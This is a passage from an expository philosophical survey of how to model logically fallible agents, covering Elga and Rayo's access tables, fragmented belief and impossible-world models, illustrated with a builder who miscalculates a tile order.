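So q cannot describe the builder, and dropping the probability axioms doesn't help, because the proof doesn't use them. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, makes a similar point about reasoning. Simple steps can reach every consequence in elementary logic, so if rationality requires us to take every simple step, it requires omniscience.

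The modeller could let q break the rule somewhere along the chain, but using an incoherent function to make decisions causes another problem. Elga and Rayo imagine someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. An incoherent function can give "use the second finger from the left" a different expected utility from "use the fourth finger from the right", although they are the same action. It isn't obvious how the modeller should decide which description counts. Elga and Rayo don't claim that this is impossible, but they prefer to keep the probability axioms and give the agent more than one credence function.

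### Lewis's railroad

The philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example of a person with several belief states in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, but he never believed all three together. He explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

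Lewis was replying to logicians who wanted to weaken the rules of logic so that a contradiction would not imply everything. He thought ordinary logic could apply within each fragment, as long as nobody reasoned from a mixture of fragments. A conclusion that follows from a single premise then holds in any fragment containing that premise, but one that needs two premises may hold in no fragment, because the premises may be in different ones. For example, the builder could have the figure 340 in one fragment and 68 in another, with no fragment containing their sum, 408.

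Robert Stalnaker applied the same idea to mathematics in *Inquiry* (1984), to keep his account of mathematical belief from reintroducing omniscience. He suggested that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each explaining her actions in a different kind of situation. All her actions can then be rational, because a coherent picture of the world guides each one, even if it isn't always the same picture.

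### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain why it matters which tasks information is available for. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books, which listed entries by number instead of by name. These books contained the same information as ordinary ones, but only they let you quickly find out whose number you had. Human memory is similar. Jack can tell you that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say simply that he has the information, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he lacks it, we predict that he can answer neither.

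Each row of an access table therefore pairs a *choice condition*, a kind of situation in which the agent has to choose, with a probability function. Each function obeys the probability axioms and covers only possible worlds. A choice condition can include anything that affects what comes to mind, such as whether someone has just mentioned a certain word, whereas Hoek relates beliefs to questions.

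Under the *fragmented choice rule*, an agent in a given condition should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to the probability function in that condition's row of the agent's table. If the table has only one row, this is the standard expected utility rule.

The builder's table needs at least two rows.

| Choice condition | Credence in 398 | Credence in 408 | Expected cost of 400 tiles | Expected cost of 410 tiles | She orders |
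|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the product at a glance | 0.9 | 0.1 | $405 | $410 | 400 |
| Splitting it into 340 + 68 | 0 | 1 | $450 | $410 | 410 |

This table distinguishes her from the builder who multiplies correctly and expects to use ten spare tiles from her shed. In both rows, that builder is 90% confident that she needs to buy 398 tiles, so splitting the product would not change her order.

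No floor of 17 by 24 needs 398 tiles, and the first row covers only possible worlds, so its 0.9 has to go to worlds where the floor is some other size. The builder still has the figures "17" and "24" in front of her, so these must be worlds where the sentence "the floor is 17 by 24" is true because some of its words mean something different. This is Stalnaker's idea that mathematical mistakes concern language. On its own, the idea seemed to make her confused about several numerals at once, but here the confusion is limited to one row. When she buys underlay, another row is active, in which the floor is 17 by 24, and she asks for the right size. Hoek's rules about parts of questions don't allow this combination, but no such rules connect the rows of an access table.

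### What a competent agent must find obvious

Without further restrictions, the rows could contain any mistake. Elga and Rayo therefore require some logical competence, which they spell out for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence is *salient* in a condition if the agent is attending to it in that condition. Each row must treat these words normally when they apply to salient sentences.

In symbols, let P[A] be the probability a row gives to the worlds where sentence A is true. If A and B are both salient, then:

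- P[not A] = 1 − P[A]
- P[A or B] = P[A] + P[B] − P[A and B]
- P[A and B] is no greater than P[A] or P[B]

If these rules held for all sentences in every row, the agent would be logically omniscient. Restricting them to salient sentences allows the agent to be ignorant of some logical facts. Suppose Watson is attending to "it is sunny" and to "it is windy and rainy" as a whole, but not to "it is rainy" separately. He must give "it is sunny, and it is windy and rainy" no more credence than "it is windy and rainy". But he need not see that "it is windy and rainy" implies "it is rainy" until he also attends to "it is rainy" separately. Elga and Rayo compare this to attending to a forest without attending to each tree.

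This avoids the argument about chains because a competent agent respects each obvious step in at least one row, but not necessarily all of them in the same row. If one row's function satisfies P₁(A1) ≤ P₁(A2) and another's satisfies P₂(A2) ≤ P₂(A3), it doesn't follow that P(A1) ≤ P(A3) holds for either function. Each step in the builder's calculation from the dimensions to 408 can hold in some row of her table even though her estimate at a glance is still 398.

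### Thinking changes every row

Elga and Rayo model thinking as a series of changes in what the agent attends to. Each new condition makes some logical information obvious. Call this information O. Every row of the table then updates on O in the standard way, known as conditioning:

new P(X) = P(X and O) / P(O)

Their detailed model covers only "and", "or" and "not", but we can extend it to the builder's arithmetic. Suppose she attends in turn to the split into 20 rows and 4 rows, to 17 × 20 = 340, to 17 × 4 = 68, and to the sum of the two. At each stage, the row for estimating at a glance loses the worlds where the sentence she has just considered is false. Assume that this row also takes "the floor needs 17 × 24 tiles" for granted. By the end, all the worlds where the floor needs 398 tiles are gone, and the probability of the worlds where it needs 408 has risen from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.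 The next time she estimates at a glance, she gets 408.

The calculation works only because she already had some credence in 408. If she had been certain of 398, P(O) would be 0 and the formula would require dividing by zero. Elga and Rayo avoid this by assuming that every row initially assigns some credence to whatever might later become obvious. They also assume that the agent has a perfect memory, so their simple model can't represent a builder who works out 408 on Monday and goes back to 398 on Tuesday.

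In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, Andy Egan (2021) objects that updating every row is far too demanding. To explain a good decision, the insight only needs to update the row that is active when the agent decides. He suggests instead that someone reasons better the more widely her insights spread. Elga and Rayo accept that a more general model would probably leave some rows unchanged. The modeller would then have to specify which ones, and the prediction of whether the builder will order correctly next month would depend on that choice.

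### Watson's bet

Elga and Rayo's main example is another of Moriarty's schemes. One of his associates offers Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, so the bet is sure to lose. But Watson can't see this at a glance. If his credence in the sentence is p, he expects to gain £100 × p − £5, so he should accept if p is above 0.05.

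An appendix to their paper shows that p can easily be that high without Watson breaking any of the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The construction starts with a probability function that treats every sentence, simple or complex, as an independent toss of a fair coin, then conditions on whatever is obvious to him. If he is attending only to the whole sentence and not to its parts, his credence in it is 1/2. The bet then seems to be worth £45 to him, and if he decides on the spot he should take it.

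He may still accept even if he attends to a few of the parts. Suppose he has n sentences in mind, including the whole sentence but not all of its parts. Some assignment of "true" or "false" to those n sentences then makes the whole sentence true without breaking any rule he finds obvious. That assignment started with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, and conditioning can't lower that probability because the assignment fits everything he conditions on. With four sentences in mind, his credence in the whole sentence is therefore at least 1/16, or 0.0625, which is still high enough for him to accept.

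But Watson can also think before he answers, and the choice rule can compare that option with the others. He works through the sentence piece by piece:

1. He attends to "S" and "not W". It becomes obvious that "S and not W" is true exactly when both parts are.
2. He attends to "S and not W" together with "S". The first half of the big sentence says that at least one of these is true. Since the first can't be true without the second, this half is true exactly when it is sunny.
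3. He treats "(S and W) or W" in the same way and sees that it is true exactly when it is windy.
4. He attends to "not (W and S)", which is true exactly when it is not both windy and sunny.
5. He puts the parts together. For the big sentence to be true, it would have to be sunny and windy but not both.

Every row of his table is now conditioned on each of these results, so every row gives the sentence a probability of 0. He expects that accepting would lose him £5, so he declines.

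His decision changed because he learned how the parts of a sentence combine, not because he learned anything about the weather. He understood the words "and", "or" and "not" throughout.

### Does the table explain anything?

With enough rows, an access table can fit any behaviour. If the builder orders 400 tiles on Tuesday and 410 on Wednesday, the modeller can add a row for each day. Several philosophers have worried that a table could end up listing what the agent tends to do without explaining why. Egan argues that some pairing of belief states with situations will always match what someone does. The problem gets worse if each row can also have its own values, which Elga and Rayo suggest as an extension.

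They answer that the modeller should choose conditions narrow enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough for the table to describe it systematically. One of their examples is a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups. When she helps a police artist draw the culprit, she just as confidently describes a fat man with no beard. Calling her confused about the beard doesn't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. A table with one row for recognizing faces and another for describing them does distinguish the two, and it also predicts what each will do at the next line-up.

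By this standard, "estimating the product at a glance" is a reasonable row. It predicts that the builder will also order too few carpet tiles for a room of the same size, and that she will get the number right if someone makes her write out the multiplication. A row for "ordering tiles on a Tuesday" predicts very little. Neither row explains why she got 398 instead of, say, 418. The modeller has to get that number from her behaviour or from a separate theory of how people miscalculate.

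Elga and Rayo do not require the rows to match parts of the mind or brain. Two creatures with very different brains could have the same table, just as they could have the same credences in standard decision theory. This makes the theory more general, but it also means psychology does not determine how to divide the table into rows.

Egan has a different objection to the choice rule, which evaluates an act only by the information the agent is using at the time. Suppose he has promised to pick up his children from school but forgets and keeps working. Given what he has in mind, working may well maximize expected utility, but he ought to have had the promise in mind. Similarly, the builder's order of 400 tiles satisfies the rule. If we think she should have remembered how to split the product before spending $400, we need another standard to say so.

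### The ace and the heart

Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo an example in which even their limited rules seem too strict. A poker player knows that the next card will come from a shuffled standard deck, and only two sentences are salient to her: "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". She correctly gives the first a probability of 4/52, the second 13/52, and their conjunction 1/52. Under the rule for "or", her credence that the card is an ace or a heart must then be exactly

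4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52

We often would not call her irrational for having a slightly different credence. For example, she might have a credence of 17/52 because she counted the ace of hearts twice.

Elga and Rayo agree that the case shows a limitation of their simple model. A realistic model would count something as obvious only if the particular agent can see it at once. They expect the details for ordinary people to be "too messy and idiosyncratic" for a short mathematical definition, and the right standard to vary with the purpose of the discussion.

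This is a sensible reply, but it leaves the modeller to decide which steps are obvious to the builder. If adding 340 and 68 counts as obvious whenever she has both numbers in mind, the second row of her table has to contain 408. If the addition doesn't count as obvious, she could split the product correctly and still order 400 tiles. The theory allows both, so the modeller has to find out how well she adds.

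Egan doubts that a less strict pass-or-fail test is what we need. Everyone he knows, including some people who are very good at logic, would fail even that test. He would prefer a measure that comes in degrees. Dogramaci's solution is to regulate how credences change through reasoning, though he thinks his approach can be combined with Elga and Rayo's.

### Mistakes in pure mathematics

The logician Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, which is roughly the set of things that fall under it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system led to a contradiction. There is no possible world where every concept has an extension in Frege's sense, so every row of his access table must give that claim probability 0. The same is true of the claim that 17 × 24 is 398. It seems to follow that Frege never believed his own principle, and that the builder doesn't believe her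 own answer.

Elga and Rayo reply that we can't read someone's beliefs off a single row. They also reject two simple rules for reading beliefs off the table. Take a crossword solver who, like Tom with the sphinx, can spell "dreamt" but fails to think of it when she needs it. Some rows of her table give a high probability to the correct spelling, while the row for the crossword gives it a low one. Under the first rule, she is confident of anything that has a high probability in at least one row, so she would be confident both that "dreamt" is spelled that way and that it isn't. Under the second, she is confident only of what has a high probability in every row, so she would not be confident of the spelling at all.

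They suggest looking at the whole table instead, and saying that someone has a set of beliefs and desires if her table predicts roughly the behaviour we would expect from a person who has them. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will look there when she wants one, offer one to a guest, and be surprised if the fridge is empty. Someone who believes Frege's principle will mostly assert it and use it in proofs. Frege's table can predict this by giving a high probability to worlds where the *sentence* expressing the principle is true. His belief shows itself mainly through language, but that doesn't make it a belief about language, just as saying "there's beer in the fridge" doesn't make a belief about beer a belief about words.

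This works quite well for the builder. She says "398" when asked for the product, writes it in her notes, and would bet on it. The row for estimating at a glance predicts all three, so she counts as believing that 17 × 24 is 398. Hoek's theory could not explain a bet on the multiplication alone. The reply may also help with the German builder who makes the same mistake in her own language. The two builders' tables concern different sentences, but the women behave similarly enough for us to say that they believe the same thing.

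Other false beliefs are harder to handle. The philosopher Hartry Field compared someone who believes he can trisect a 60-degree angle with someone who believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are necessarily false, but the first person will pick up a compass and the second will pick up coloured pencils. Field doubted that their attitudes to sentences could explain this difference, or that dividing their beliefs into compartments would help much. The builder's order is easier to explain because some possible floors need 398 tiles, so her row can give those floors a high probability. No possible world contains the trisection that the first person has in mind. His table can give a high probability only to worlds where the words "I will trisect this angle" are true, and it is unclear why that would make him pick up a compass.

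### Omniscience within a row

Each row of an access table is logically perfect with respect to its possible worlds. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this brings back much of the original problem. Suppose that in some row an agent is certain that the sentences A and "if A, then B" are true, and that whenever a conditional and its antecedent are true, its consequent is true too. Then B is true in every world to which the row gives any probability. If "if B, then C" is also true in all those worlds, so is C, and so on. In that row, she is therefore certain of every sentence that can be derived by this rule from the sentences she accepts there, however long the derivation.

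Elga and Rayo's requirement is weaker than this because it covers only particular sentences. When "S" and "W" are salient, the agent must treat "S and W" correctly. The requirement does not yet cover "W and (S and W)", because "S and W" is not itself salient. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to believe, since all the parts of the longer sentence are already in the agent's mind. They also point out that people learn rules in their general form. For example, first-year logic students know that the rule about "if" holds for all sentences, and this doesn't make them omniscient. Bjerring and Tang argue that a model is faulty if it can avoid omniscience only by denying that students know this.

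A defender could split the agent more finely, so that the premises and the general rule are never in the same row. Bjerring and Tang reply that they know of no psychological evidence that minds are so fragmented, and that Lewis's example of the street and the railroad doesn't suggest it. Also, if a rule can always be missing from the row where it is needed, we can't expect the agent to draw even simple conclusions, and Elga and Rayo introduced their requirement to ensure that she does. A defender could instead say that knowing a rule is just a habit of usually following it. Bjerring and Tang answer that people may have such habits but can also know the rule as a general fact, and the model still has to allow for that.

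This objection probably doesn't defeat the first row of the builder's table, because someone who estimates at a glance may not be thinking about the rules of multiplication. It is a bigger problem for the second row, where she uses the rule for splitting a product and surely knows that it works for all numbers. If that row contains the general rule, together with the times tables and the rules for adding, it also contains the answer to every other multiplication. She should then be certain that 4,817 × 2,946 = 14,190,882 as soon as she splits 17 × 24 into 340 + 68.

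## Adding impossible worlds in which the mistake is true

Every row of the builder's access table covers only possible worlds. A modeller can drop that restriction and let her give credence to an impossible world where the floor is 17 by 24 and needs 398 tiles. Hintikka adopted this solution to his dilemma, and the logician Veikko Rantala explicitly formalized it in 1982.

A world in a model only has to specify which sentences are true. In a possible world, truth follows the usual rules, so "not A" is true exactly when A isn't, and "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are. In an impossible world, truth doesn't have to follow any rules. Halpern and Pucella attach a list of sentences to each impossible world and count a sentence as true there if it is on the list. The list can contain both A and "not A", or neither.

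Some philosophers think impossible worlds are as concrete as our own, and others think they are just sets of sentences. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, stays neutral because his theory of credence requires only that each world make each thing the agent has an opinion about either true or false.

Lipman asked what could justify including an inconsistent state in a model. Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, answers that the ordinary account of belief already requires it. On that account, someone believes A if she has ruled out every state where A is false, and does not believe B if she has left open some state where B is false. If A implies B and she believes A but not B, she must have left open a state where A is true and B is false, and any such state is impossible.

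### Why not just list her beliefs?

There are simpler ways to stop beliefs from spreading to all their consequences. For example, someone might believe that it is sunny but not that it is sunny or windy. A *neighbourhood structure* lists the propositions she believes, each of them a set of states. The modeller lists the set of sunny states and leaves out the larger set of states that are sunny or windy. In an *awareness structure*, she believes a sentence only if it is true in every state she considers possible and she is aware of it, so the modeller leaves "it is sunny or windy" out of the sentences she is aware of.

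An awareness structure can separate claims that are true in the same states, such as "17 × 24 = 408" and "408 = 408", but a neighbourhood structure can't. Cozic's main objection to both is that they add nothing new that a decision rule can use, since such rules take a set of states as input and compare what each act leads to in each state.

Suppose the modeller filters "the floor needs 408 tiles" out of the builder's awareness. She no longer believes it, but the floor is still 17 by 24 in every state she considers possible, so she orders 410, as in the standard model. If the modeller instead represents her beliefs as a list of propositions, he could apply the decision rule to the smallest set of states on the list, but the floor is 17 by 24 in all of those states too. He could also invent a rule that uses the whole list or the wording of each sentence, but Cozic doubts that any natural rule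 of this kind exists. If he adds impossible states, he can keep the old rule and apply it to more states.

Awareness and impossible worlds differ more once probability is added. Halpern and Pucella show that, without probability, both can represent an agent who knows any finite set of sentences. The proof for awareness uses an agent who considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so the awareness filter alone determines what she knows. This doesn't work for an agent with credences, because she needs at least one world to assign probability to. In an awareness structure with probabilities, all the usual laws of probability still hold, so equivalent sentences get equal credence, whereas with impossible worlds the only law left is that each credence lies between 0 and 1.

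The filter also gives an odd picture of the builder's mind. In Halpern and Pucella's example, Alice doesn't know whether a certain number is prime, which it is. An awareness structure can represent her with a single world where the number is prime and she is unaware of it. That describes someone who can't work out the answer, not someone who thinks the number might not be prime. The builder thinks 398 is probably right, so a model of her needs a state where it is. The filter in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, which tests whether an agent grasps a sentence's topic, would not help either, since the builder understands tiles and multiplication.

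### Spreading credence over impossible states

Cozic's probabilistic structure has four parts:

- a set S of ordinary states
- a set S′ of impossible states
- an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence in every state, which follows the usual rules in S but not necessarily in S′
- a probability distribution P over all the states in S and S′ together

The agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the states where it is true:

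Cr(A) = the sum of P(s), over all states s in S or S′ where A is true

The probabilities of the states still add up to 1. Only the truth of sentences behaves strangely.

Cozic's numerical example uses the sentences p, "it is sunny", and q, "it is windy". It has four ordinary states and one impossible state.

| State | Probability | Is p true? | Is "p or q" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny and windy | 1/8 | Yes | Yes |
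| Sunny, not windy | 1/8 | Yes | Yes |
| Windy, not sunny | 1/8 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 1/8 | No | No |
| Impossible state | 1/2 | Yes | No |

The agent's credence in p is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/2 = 3/4, but her credence in "p or q" is 3/8. She is more confident that it is sunny than that it is sunny or windy, which no probability function over possible worlds allows.

Now suppose she learns that p implies "p or q". In Cozic's model she conditions on this, which deletes the impossible state, the only one where p is true and "p or q" is false. The four ordinary states now have probability 1/4 each, so her credence in p falls to 1/2 and her credence in "p or q" rises to 3/4. In general, after she learns that A implies B, B is true in every remaining state where A is true, so she can't have more credence in A than in B.

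### The tile order with an impossible state

The builder needs only one state of each kind.

| | 17 by 24, needs 398 tiles (impossible, credence 0.9) | 17 by 24, needs 408 tiles (possible, credence 0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 400 | $400 | $450 | $405 |
| Order 410 | $410 | $410 | $410 |

The numbers are the same as before, and she orders 400. But the dimensions are now part of both states, so the model also predicts that she will buy underlay in the right size. Hoek's theory could not combine these two purchases, and Elga and Rayo needed a separate row for each. If she learns that a floor of 17 by 24 needs 408 tiles, she rules out the impossible state, becomes certain of 408, and orders 410.

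The model can also say what happens when her apprentice remarks that 17 × 20 = 340. For that, the impossible state has to be more specific about where she went wrong. Suppose she has three possible slips in mind, with these credences:

| State | 17 × 20 | 17 × 4 | Total | Credence before the remark | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the first product | 330 | 68 | 398 | 0.6 | 0 |
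| Slip in the second product | 340 | 58 | 398 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Slip in the addition | 340 | 68 | 398 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| No slip | 340 | 68 | 408 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The remark deletes the first state. Her credence in 408 rises to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the expected cost of ordering 400 tiles rises to $412.50. She now orders 410, although she still thinks 398 is more likely. With two coarse states, the modeller had to adjust her credence by hand, but here the size of the change follows from how she spread her credence over the slips.

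Schwarz doubts that states like these describe ordinary mistakes. His example is a chess move he made that let his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If he gave credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, was it one where the opponent couldn't move their bishop, or one where moving it was no threat? Neither seems right, because he knew that the bishop could move and that moving it was a threat. Similarly, the builder may not have made any of the three slips.

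A modeller can add a state where all the steps are correct but the floor still needs 398 tiles. The apprentice could then recite all three steps without ruling out that state, and would rule it out only when she noticed what the steps together imply. This fits her behaviour, but it doesn't explain why she failed to notice or what would prompt her to. Schwarz thinks explaining that requires a model of how people store and retrieve information.

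### States of nature with the wrong prices

Cozic also gives a version that doesn't use sentences. His example is someone buying insurance who knows the formula for her final wealth but can't work out the exact amounts. He defines an *extended state* as a state of nature paired with a consequence for each available act. The extended state is ordinary if all the consequences are correct, and impossible otherwise.

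The builder has one state of nature, a floor of 17 by 24, and two extended states. In one of them, 400 tiles cost $400, which is wrong, and in the other they cost $450. The woman who multiplies correctly but expects to find ten tiles in her shed has two states of nature, one with the tiles and one without, and the right cost in each. Extended states therefore distinguish the two women without describing any arithmetic. But they can't represent the apprentice's remark, because neither of the builder's extended states specifies anything about 17 × 20.

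Cozic applies a cautious rule called maximin to these states. It picks the act whose worst outcome is best. Under this rule the builder would order 410, because 400 might cost her $450. To explain her actual order we need expected utility, which Cozic leaves to other work, including Lipman's.

Cozic also points out that agents in his models still apply the choice rule perfectly. The builder can't multiply 17 by 24, but in the model she calculates 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $450 without a mistake. He leaves this as an open question.

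### Choosing the states

List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, gives a method for constructing the impossible states, which so far have simply been assumed. In one of his examples, someone has a credence of 0.8 that Orwell is a writer but only 0.1 that Blair is, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. List wants to allow this without also allowing different credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author".

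The modeller begins with a set of sentences in which every sentence has a negation. He then decides which sets of these sentences are *tenable*, meaning roughly that the agent can't currently tell that they conflict. The test has to meet four conditions:

1. A sentence and its negation are never tenable together.
2. Every part of a tenable set is tenable.
3. The empty set is tenable.
4. Any tenable set can grow into a tenable set that contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation.

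The largest tenable sets then serve as the agent's worlds. She spreads her credence over them, and her credence in a sentence is the sum of her credences in the worlds that contain it. Her credences obey the probability axioms relative to these worlds, even if some of the worlds are impossible.

The builder's case can be described with three sentences, "the floor is 17 by 24", "400 tiles are enough" and "5 tiles are enough", and their negations. Choosing one sentence from each pair gives eight combinations. She has measured the floor, which rules out four, and she would never accept that 5 tiles are enough, which rules out two more. In the remaining two, the floor is 17 by 24 and 5 tiles are not enough, and they differ only on whether 400 are. These are the two states in the table for the tile order.

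List argues that even if everyone has their own worlds, we can compare what different people consider possible, as long as we hold the sentences fixed. If the apprentice has done the sum, he has only one of the builder's two worlds, so she recognizes every possibility he does and one more. When two people each recognize a possibility the other doesn't, we can use all the worlds that at least one of them finds tenable.

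List's worlds match what Pettigrew, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, calls *personally possible* worlds. These are the worlds a person hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. In Pettigrew's main example, someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, but hasn't noticed that C means "A or B".

| What she has learned | Personally possible worlds | Restriction on her credences |
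|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All 8 combinations of true and false | None, apart from lying between 0 and 1 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | Cr(C) is at least Cr(A) and at least Cr(B), and at most Cr(A) + Cr(B) |
| A and B can't both be true | 3 | Cr(C) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) |

Each probability rule applies to her only once she learns the logic behind it. Pettigrew supports this standard partly with arguments about bets that are sure to lose.

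Dogramaci worries that such a standard is empty, since any proposition could be false in someone's personally possible worlds. Pettigrew replies that it still constrains each person. He has proved certain formulas many times while teaching logic, so he has ruled out the worlds where they are false and has to be certain of them, though his students may not have to be.

Another objection is that a sentence might be true in all of someone's personally possible worlds without her realizing it. Pettigrew says this can't happen because the person must have ruled out the other worlds herself, but that doesn't seem to follow. In the table of slips, the builder could rule out one slip on Monday, another on Tuesday and the last on Wednesday. Only the correct state would then be left, but she might never have thought about the three results together. The modeller can avoid this by including the state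 where every step is correct and the total is still 398, but he has to remember to do so.

### Beliefs that nobody could express

Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, argues that impossible worlds fit badly with probability. He considers a set of worlds that includes, for every set of sentences, a world where exactly those sentences are true. His argument relies on two further assumptions. One is that some language, not necessarily a human one, has a sentence for each of the agent's beliefs. The other, which is standard in probability theory, is that if she has a credence in a set of worlds, she also has one in the set of all the other worlds, and if she has credences in two sets, she also has one in their overlap.

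The problem arises even in a language with only two sentences, "the floor needs 408 tiles" and "the floor does not need 408 tiles". There are four worlds: one where both sentences are true, one where only the first is, one where only the second is, and one where neither is. These worlds form 16 sets, but each sentence expresses only one set, the worlds where it is true, so no sentence expresses the other 14.

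Suppose the builder has a credence of 0.1 in "the floor needs 408 tiles". By the rules of probability, she has a credence of 0.9 in the set of worlds where that sentence isn't true. This set is not the content of "the floor does not need 408 tiles", because some worlds make both sentences true and others make neither true. So in this model she has a high credence in a set of worlds that no sentence expresses. Elliott shows that with a rich set of worlds, at least as many of her credences are in inexpressible sets as in expressible ones.

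The obvious repair is to make "not" and "and" behave normally in every world. Elliott argues that the modeller has little choice about this, given the mild assumption that for any three sentences that can be true together, there is a world where all three are true and none of their plain negations is. Then only a sentence logically equivalent to "not S" could be true in exactly the worlds where S isn't. The modeller could choose "not not not S" as that sentence, but then the agent would always see that S is equivalent to S with six negations in front of it, while possibly missing that it is equivalent to S with two.

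Once "not" and "and" behave normally, however, the agent is logically omniscient about everything that can be expressed with them, which is a large part of logic. From A, she would always infer "it is not the case that both A and B are false", even though she might fail to infer "A or B".

Elliott considers several replies:

- *Some thoughts can't be put into words.* There may be a few, perhaps about what an experience is like. But it is hard to believe that a builder with an opinion about tiles also has an inexpressible one.
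- *Credence in an inexpressible set is another attitude.* It could measure how strongly she rejects the corresponding sentence. This works for "all the other worlds" but not in general for overlaps.
- *She has credences only in the sets that sentences express.* Elliott answers that the probabilities of worlds then become a complicated way of listing her credences in sentences. Giving up the usual structure also undermines many of the proofs that connect credences with choices.
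- *Her credences are coherent after all.* Elliott mostly favours this reply, and thinks people may be closer to the standard model than they seem.

Pettigrew's framework already restricts credences in the way the third reply suggests, since it doesn't require a belief for every set of worlds. Similarly, List's set of sentences can contain just the few that the agent is considering, and she needs credences in only some of the propositions built from them, provided that a full probability function could extend those credences. "Not" also behaves normally in all of List's worlds. In the two-state model of the tile order, the only sets of worlds are each state alone, both together, and neither, and none of these is mysterious.

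Elliott's complaint about complicated lists also seems weaker when the modeller wants to explain choices. The modeller can use the states to predict what the builder will pay for each order and how the apprentice's remark will affect her, but can't do this with only a list of her credences in sentences. The states require more information, however. As Pettigrew notes, different ways of weighting the worlds can give the same credences in sentences. The modeller can't tell from a credence of 0.9 in 398 how the builder divides it among the possible slips, and her reaction to the remark depends on that division.

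Bjerring and Schwarz argue in *Granularity problems* that adding impossible worlds means abandoning most of what made possible worlds attractive, and that a theory can distinguish contents too finely as well as too coarsely. Jago holds in *A Granular Synthesis* that a position between these two extremes is worth taking seriously.

### Keeping out the absurdities

With no limits on which worlds the model can include, a modeller can represent any credences. Elliott gives a simple method that works even for a builder with absurd opinions. Suppose she has credences of 0.9 in "the floor needs 398 tiles", 0.5 in "5 tiles are enough" and 0.1 in "the floor needs 408 tiles". The modeller gives 0.1 to a world where all three sentences are true, 0.4 to one where only the first two are, 0.4 to one where only the first is, and 0.1 to one where none are. Because the model can fit this builder as easily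 as the real one, it doesn't tell us much about either.

It is tempting to keep the subtly impossible worlds and throw out the blatantly impossible ones. David Lewis wrote to the philosopher Graham Priest that all the uses of impossibilities seemed to need this distinction, and that it was "just what I don't understand". Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, makes it precise for an agent who always draws any conclusion that is one step of propositional logic away. For her, a world is blatantly impossible if a single step is enough to expose a contradiction in it. He proves that no collection of worlds can meet all three of these conditions:

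1. It contains some impossible worlds.
2. Every world settles every sentence.
3. It contains no blatantly impossible worlds.

The chain of obvious steps from the floor's dimensions to 408 helps show why. If every sentence in the chain is either true or false in a world, and that world has the right dimensions but the wrong total, then somewhere in the chain a true sentence is followed by a false one, even though the step between them is obvious.

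List's small set of sentences avoids the problem by giving up the second condition. If the set contains the dimensions and the total but none of the steps in between, the builder's impossible world assigns no truth value to those steps and so doesn't violate any of them. This works only as long as she doesn't think about the steps. Once the modeller adds them all to the set, he has to either accept a blatantly impossible world or give up the impossible world altogether.

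Cozic's structures let a modeller constrain one logical word at a time. If "or" behaves normally even in impossible states, credence in "A or B" must be at least the credence in A and at most the sum of the credences in A and B. This would rule out the mistake about sunny and windy weather. It would still let the poker player who counts the ace of hearts twice have a credence of 17/52 in "an ace or a heart", but not 18/52.

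Pettigrew doesn't distinguish subtly impossible worlds from blatantly impossible ones. He holds that someone who fails to rule out an impossible world is irrational if ruling it out would have been worth the effort. This explains why we criticize people more for missing easy steps, and why a logic teacher has less excuse than a student. But this is a standard for judging people. To predict the builder's order, a modeller still has to know which worlds the builder has ruled out.

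Halpern and Pucella suggest generating the worlds from a rough description of the situation and using a simple test to screen out the clearly impossible ones. Suppose an agent wonders which of k numbers are prime. The modeller includes a world for each of the 2^k combinations of answers, without specifying how multiplication works. A simple test might remove the worlds where 3 is not prime, but it could not determine whether 2^24036583 − 1 is prime. The modeller can represent further thought by giving the test more resources, so that it removes more worlds.

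A similar test works well for the builder. Suppose she can see at once that the product ends in 8, because 7 × 4 = 28, and that it lies between 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 30 = 510. This rules out 5 and 397 but leaves 17 possible answers, from 348 to 508, including both 398 and 408. With a little more effort, she could cast out nines. The product of 17 and 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 9, while 398 leaves 2. Of the 17 answers, only 408 and 498 also pass this test.

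The test explains why she might believe 398 and would never believe 5, but not why she gives 398 a credence of 0.9 and 418 a credence of zero, when 418 passes the quick check just as easily. Cozic acknowledges this limit, and describes impossible states as a framework for expressing realistic beliefs, not a theory of which beliefs people have. The modeller has to get the builder's credences from another source, most obviously the orders she places.

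## Inferring the agent's states from her choices

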